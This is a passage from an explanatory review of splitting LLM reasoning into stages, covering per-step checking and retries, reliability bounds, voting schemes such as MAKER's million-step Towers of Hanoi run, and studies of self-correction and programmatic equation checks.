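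The few results on subquestions themselves are more favourable. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested questions that needed two facts from texts in different languages, and found that prompting with subquestions did substantially better than simply telling the model to reason step by step. The paper suggests that a model's own explanation may not follow the true structure of the question.

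*D-CORE* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had to make several tool calls. The model wrote 1,616 tokens of reasoning when given the whole request. When the researchers replaced the request with three subtasks, it wrote 799 in total and got the right answer. The researchers chose this one case as an illustration, and they note that the approach does not always work.

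A correct set of subquestions does not guarantee a correct answer. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) gave a model the original question, the correct earlier steps and the next subquestion, and the model's accuracy on that step was usually 80–90%. The paper concludes that many failures on whole problems do not come from an inability to do single steps. That may be true, but 85% accuracy per step is not high enough to rule out accumulated errors, because under the product rule a five-step solution would be right only 44% of the time.

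Decomposition can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* gives an example in which the model answered a question correctly when asked directly, but failed when it followed a correct decomposition because it got the intermediate facts wrong. Its direct answer probably came from a shortcut rather than from those facts. In another case, the model invented a date when asked directly but reached the right answer through the subquestions.

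The case for separate calls with reasoning models is strongest when the input is long. Splitting helped on the ledgers that Anchan and Sen tested, and recursive sub-calls helped GPT-5 compare entries across a long text. The models in both cases could reason at length in one call, but splitting still helped, probably because each call had less text to search. On the short maths problems that Bu and colleagues used, a single call usually did better.

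## Checking and retrying between stages

When each step has its own call, a program can check an answer before any later step uses it. In the café problem, one line of code could recompute 3 × $2, reject a reply of $5 and repeat only that call. Least-to-Most and Decomposed Prompting both allow such checks and retries wherever one step passes its answer to another, though neither includes them by default.

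Retrying a single stage keeps the steps that were right, while rerunning the whole problem discards them. Suppose a problem has two parts and a model solves each half the time. If the model runs the whole problem twice, there is a 44% chance that at least one run gets both parts right. If it tries each part twice, the chance of getting a right answer to both rises to 56%, because the right answers can come from different tries. With ten parts, the chances are 0.2% and 5.6%. But separate tries help only if there is a way to check which try was right.

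### How reliable a checked chain can be

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* analyses a simple procedure. At each step, the model writes an answer and a check accepts or rejects it. The program keeps the first answer that passes and otherwise tries again from the same point. If every attempt at a step fails the check, the whole run stops. Four quantities describe the procedure:

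- **N** is the number of steps.
- **R** is the cap on attempts at each step.
- **ρ** is the rejection rate, the probability that the check rejects an attempt, whether or not the attempt was right.
- **α** is the error rate among accepted answers.

The values of ρ and α are upper limits that have to hold at every step the run reaches with all its earlier answers correct. All R attempts at a step fail the check with probability at most ρ^R, so some answer passes with probability at least 1 − ρ^R. That answer is right with probability at least 1 − α. Over N steps, this gives

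P(every step right) ≥ [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

which is the product rule with a checked step in place of an unchecked one.

Raising R lowers ρ^R, the probability that all R attempts are rejected, but does not change α. Let w be the probability that a single attempt is wrong and still passes. An attempt passes with probability 1 − ρ, so the share of passing answers that are wrong is w / (1 − ρ). This share is the same on every attempt because each retry uses the same prompt and check.

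If a handler is right 90% of the time, and a check passes 95% of the handler's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, then ρ is 0.135 and α is about 0.012. The table gives the bound for a chain of twelve such steps.

| Procedure | All twelve steps right |
|---|---|
| No check | 28% |
| Check, up to 3 attempts | 84% |
| Same check, up to 10 attempts | 87% |
| Check that passes only 1% of wrong answers, up to 3 attempts | 95% |

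Seven more attempts per step add three points, while a better check adds eleven.

Even with unlimited retries, the bound cannot exceed (1 − α)^N. To guarantee 95% reliability over 100 steps, α must be below 1 − 0.95^(1/100), which is about 0.0005, or one wrong answer in roughly 2,000 accepted ones. The paper gives a hypothetical case with 100 steps, a check that rejects half of all attempts, an α of 0.0002 and a cap of 12 attempts per step. The bound is then just over 95.6%. A cap of 8 would lower it to 66%, because about one step in 256 would run out of attempts. The cap of 12 allows up to 1,200 attempts for the whole task, but the expected total is below 200 because the average step needs fewer than two.

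This is a worst-case guarantee, so a system whose later steps can repair earlier mistakes, as a merging call sometimes does, may reach 95% with a higher α. The analysis also assumes that a correct accepted answer contains everything the next step needs. In the café problem, for example, checking the arithmetic for each drink would not reveal that the lattes are missing.

A stricter check lowers α but tends to reject more right answers as well. Suppose a program runs a noisy check nine times on each answer, and each run passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If all nine runs have to pass, only about one wrong answer in two million gets through, but so do only 39% of the right ones. If only a majority has to pass, 99.9% of right answers get through, along with 2% of wrong ones. The paper proves that as chains get longer, a majority rule can reach the required α with more runs while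 still accepting most right answers, whereas the unanimous rule accepts right answers more and more rarely. Both results assume that the runs err independently. If the check is a model that misreads the problem in the same way each time, running it again adds little.

### What the reuse experiments measured

The experiments in the paper do not test this bound. They used eight open reasoning models and the 250 pairs of maths problems that Zhang, Sun and colleagues had joined to test the product rule. Each model wrote several answers to the first problem. The program selected up to four of them and had the model answer the second problem after each one. A pair counted as a success if any of these continuations solved the second problem. The table shows the averages for four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

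| What the second prompt contained | Second problem solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the first problem | 36.2% |
| The first answer | 57.2% |
| The first answer and its reasoning | 58.3% |

These figures are weaker evidence for passing answers on than they look. The second problem did not depend on the first, so the first answer could not have helped with the maths. The answer-only prompt also included a note that the second question was a different problem and an instruction to think step by step, while the prompt with no context contained only the question. This difference in wording may explain much of the 21-point gap.

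The same problem affects a comparison of two ways to select the first answers. One used the reference solutions, and the other took the model's most common answer if it had at least half the votes. Success on the second problem differed by at most 1.6 points for any model. This is weak evidence of how well voting finds right answers, since a wrong first answer did not necessarily hurt the second. The paper does not report how often the staged procedure solved both problems, so it does not establish that reuse works better than restarting.

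Its arithmetic tests do show that retries help only when the model sometimes gives the right answer. The smallest DeepSeek model got 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 right on the first attempt, but produced a right answer within 32 attempts for 98% of them. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, it produced no right answers in 32 attempts.

### A million moves without an error

A vote among several attempts can replace a check when nobody knows the right answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used votes to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks, one at a time, from one peg to another, using a third, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

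Their system, MAKER, gives every move its own step. Each call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns one move and the new position. The program samples replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for the vote, the right answer wins with probability

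1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p at 99% and k at 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million steps, so it would solve the whole puzzle 34% of the time. With k at 4, that rises to 99%. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Unlike adding retries, collecting more votes lowers α, because a larger k makes the rule for accepting an answer stricter.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, with k = 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Khot and colleagues had recovered badly formatted answers with an extraction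 handler, but here bad formatting often went with bad reasoning, so discarding the reply was safer.

One step needed 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some replies the model took the first disk in a list as the top one. Two wrong answers then moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2. The right answer won, but voting handles a misreading badly when the model repeats it.

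Several features of the puzzle made the result possible. Every prompt contained the complete strategy (move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move, and make the only other legal move in between), so neither the model nor the team had to find a decomposition. The next step depends only on the current position and the last move, so starting each call afresh loses nothing. Each step has one right answer in a fixed format, so a program can count votes by exact match. The error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, and the team could measure it in advance because the right moves were known. A few lines of code could also solve the puzzle, so MAKER shows how reliably a model can execute known steps, not how well it can plan.

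A preliminary experiment came closer to Decomposed Prompting. On multiplication, gpt-4.1-mini split the problems itself, and further calls voted on the candidate splits and on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging for voting on decompositions, but there are well-known ways to split multiplication.

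### When the majority is wrong

If a model gets a step right less than half the time and always makes the same mistake, taking more votes makes the final answer less likely to be right. When the model is right 45% of the time, voting until one answer leads by 3 picks the right answer 35% of the time, and voting until one leads by 10 picks it only 12% of the time.

This happens in practice. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested making one model call per move on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but with 12 or more pieces a side, o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

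| Pieces on each side | One call per move | With voting | With voting and lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With voting, a small model completed a million moves of one puzzle, but o4-mini could not complete 195 moves of another. The average error rate is therefore of little use in predicting whether voting will work, since a consistent error at one step is enough to stop the run. Pushkin and Abbé tested voting without MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious replies, but they doubt that the rule would catch errors the model makes with confidence.

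The lookahead version first samples several single moves. If they disagree, the model plays out eight moves from the current position and from the previous one, and the program chooses the next move by a vote across these longer sequences. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a reason to revise it within the same reply. The longer sequences restore some of the context that one-move calls remove. Lookahead cannot help when all the first samples agree on a wrong move, because the program accepts that move immediately.

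The difficult moves also differed between models, so taking votes from several models might get some of them right. The paper did not test this.

### Noticing an error without fixing it

In these schemes, the model makes a fresh attempt after a rejection, and the new answer must also pass the check or win a vote. A common design that takes less compute has a model review and correct an answer, then passes on whatever it writes. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied two versions of this design. In one, a model reviewed its own answer once. In the other, three copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds.

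They counted a change of answer as detecting an error, then checked whether the new answer was right. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong. How often a model changed its answer varied far more. In the group version, the rate ranged from 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard MATH problems to 21% for gpt-4.1 on AIME competition problems.

A high share of wrong revisions does not by itself lower accuracy, since replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score unchanged. Accuracy falls when right answers become wrong. When gpt-4.1 reviewed its own answers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. It changed about 22% of its answers, and about a third of the new ones were right. If all the changed answers had been wrong before, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points. Instead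 it fell by 2, so roughly 9% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong or become unreadable. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer.

The results do not rule out review. "Detection" here includes changes caused by chance or formatting, the models ran without extended reasoning, and most of them are now old. The group version also raised accuracy on the hardest tests, by 8.5 points for gpt-4.1 on AIME, which Nilayam and colleagues attribute mainly to majority voting among the copies. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), an older and smaller study, found a similar gap when it tested detection and correction separately. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions to maths word problems as wrong, but corrected only 26.8% when told to check its work.

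Correction gives weak results partly because the answers that need fixing come mostly from questions that are hard for the model, where a second try is also likely to fail. A checked chain can reject a second wrong answer as it did the first, but a review with no further check passes it to the next stage.

### Which steps have a cheap check

Arithmetic and algebra are the clearest cases for checking by program. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), a program read a model's solution as the model wrote it, picked out the equations and tested each one numerically with a computer algebra system. Each test took about 25 milliseconds and required no model call. When an equation failed, the program deleted the text after it, added a note giving the values of the two sides but not the correction, and let the model continue.

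On 2,700 symbolic maths problems, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B, with 6–7% more tokens. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points among solutions that contained an error the program could detect. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the improvement came from problems it solved on only some attempts, which is consistent with the arithmetic retries. The experiment also shows that checking does not require stages designed in advance, since the program can interrupt a single reply at the line that failed.

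The checker tests each equation separately, without the problem statement, so it cannot detect a misreading or a wrong premise behind a correct calculation. In the café problem, it would catch 3 × $2 = $5 but pass $6 + $6 + $2 = $14, which is added correctly but leaves out the lattes. It would also pass 3.64% + 2.18% = 5.82% from the census question about Orem, where the figures should not have been added.

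| Step | Cheap check | Errors that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation | Recompute it with code | Wrong inputs or the wrong operation |
| A puzzle move | Test it against the rules | A legal move that leads nowhere |
| A piece of code | Run it on tests | Faults that the tests do not cover |
| A fact from a passage | Ask again and compare answers | A misreading that the model repeats |
| A list of subproblems | None in general | A missing or irrelevant question |

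When code can recompute the whole step, as it can for last letters or a single product, it is simpler to make that code the handler, as Decomposed Prompting allows. A separate check is most useful where testing an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, a program can confirm that a route through a maze reaches the exit, or that a number solves an equation, without being able to find either.

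The list of subproblems is the hardest thing to check, because writing a program to do it requires knowing in advance what a complete list contains. A model can compare the list with the original problem, or vote among several lists as in the multiplication experiment. But if the same model writes the lists and judges them, it may overlook the same item, such as the lattes, both times.
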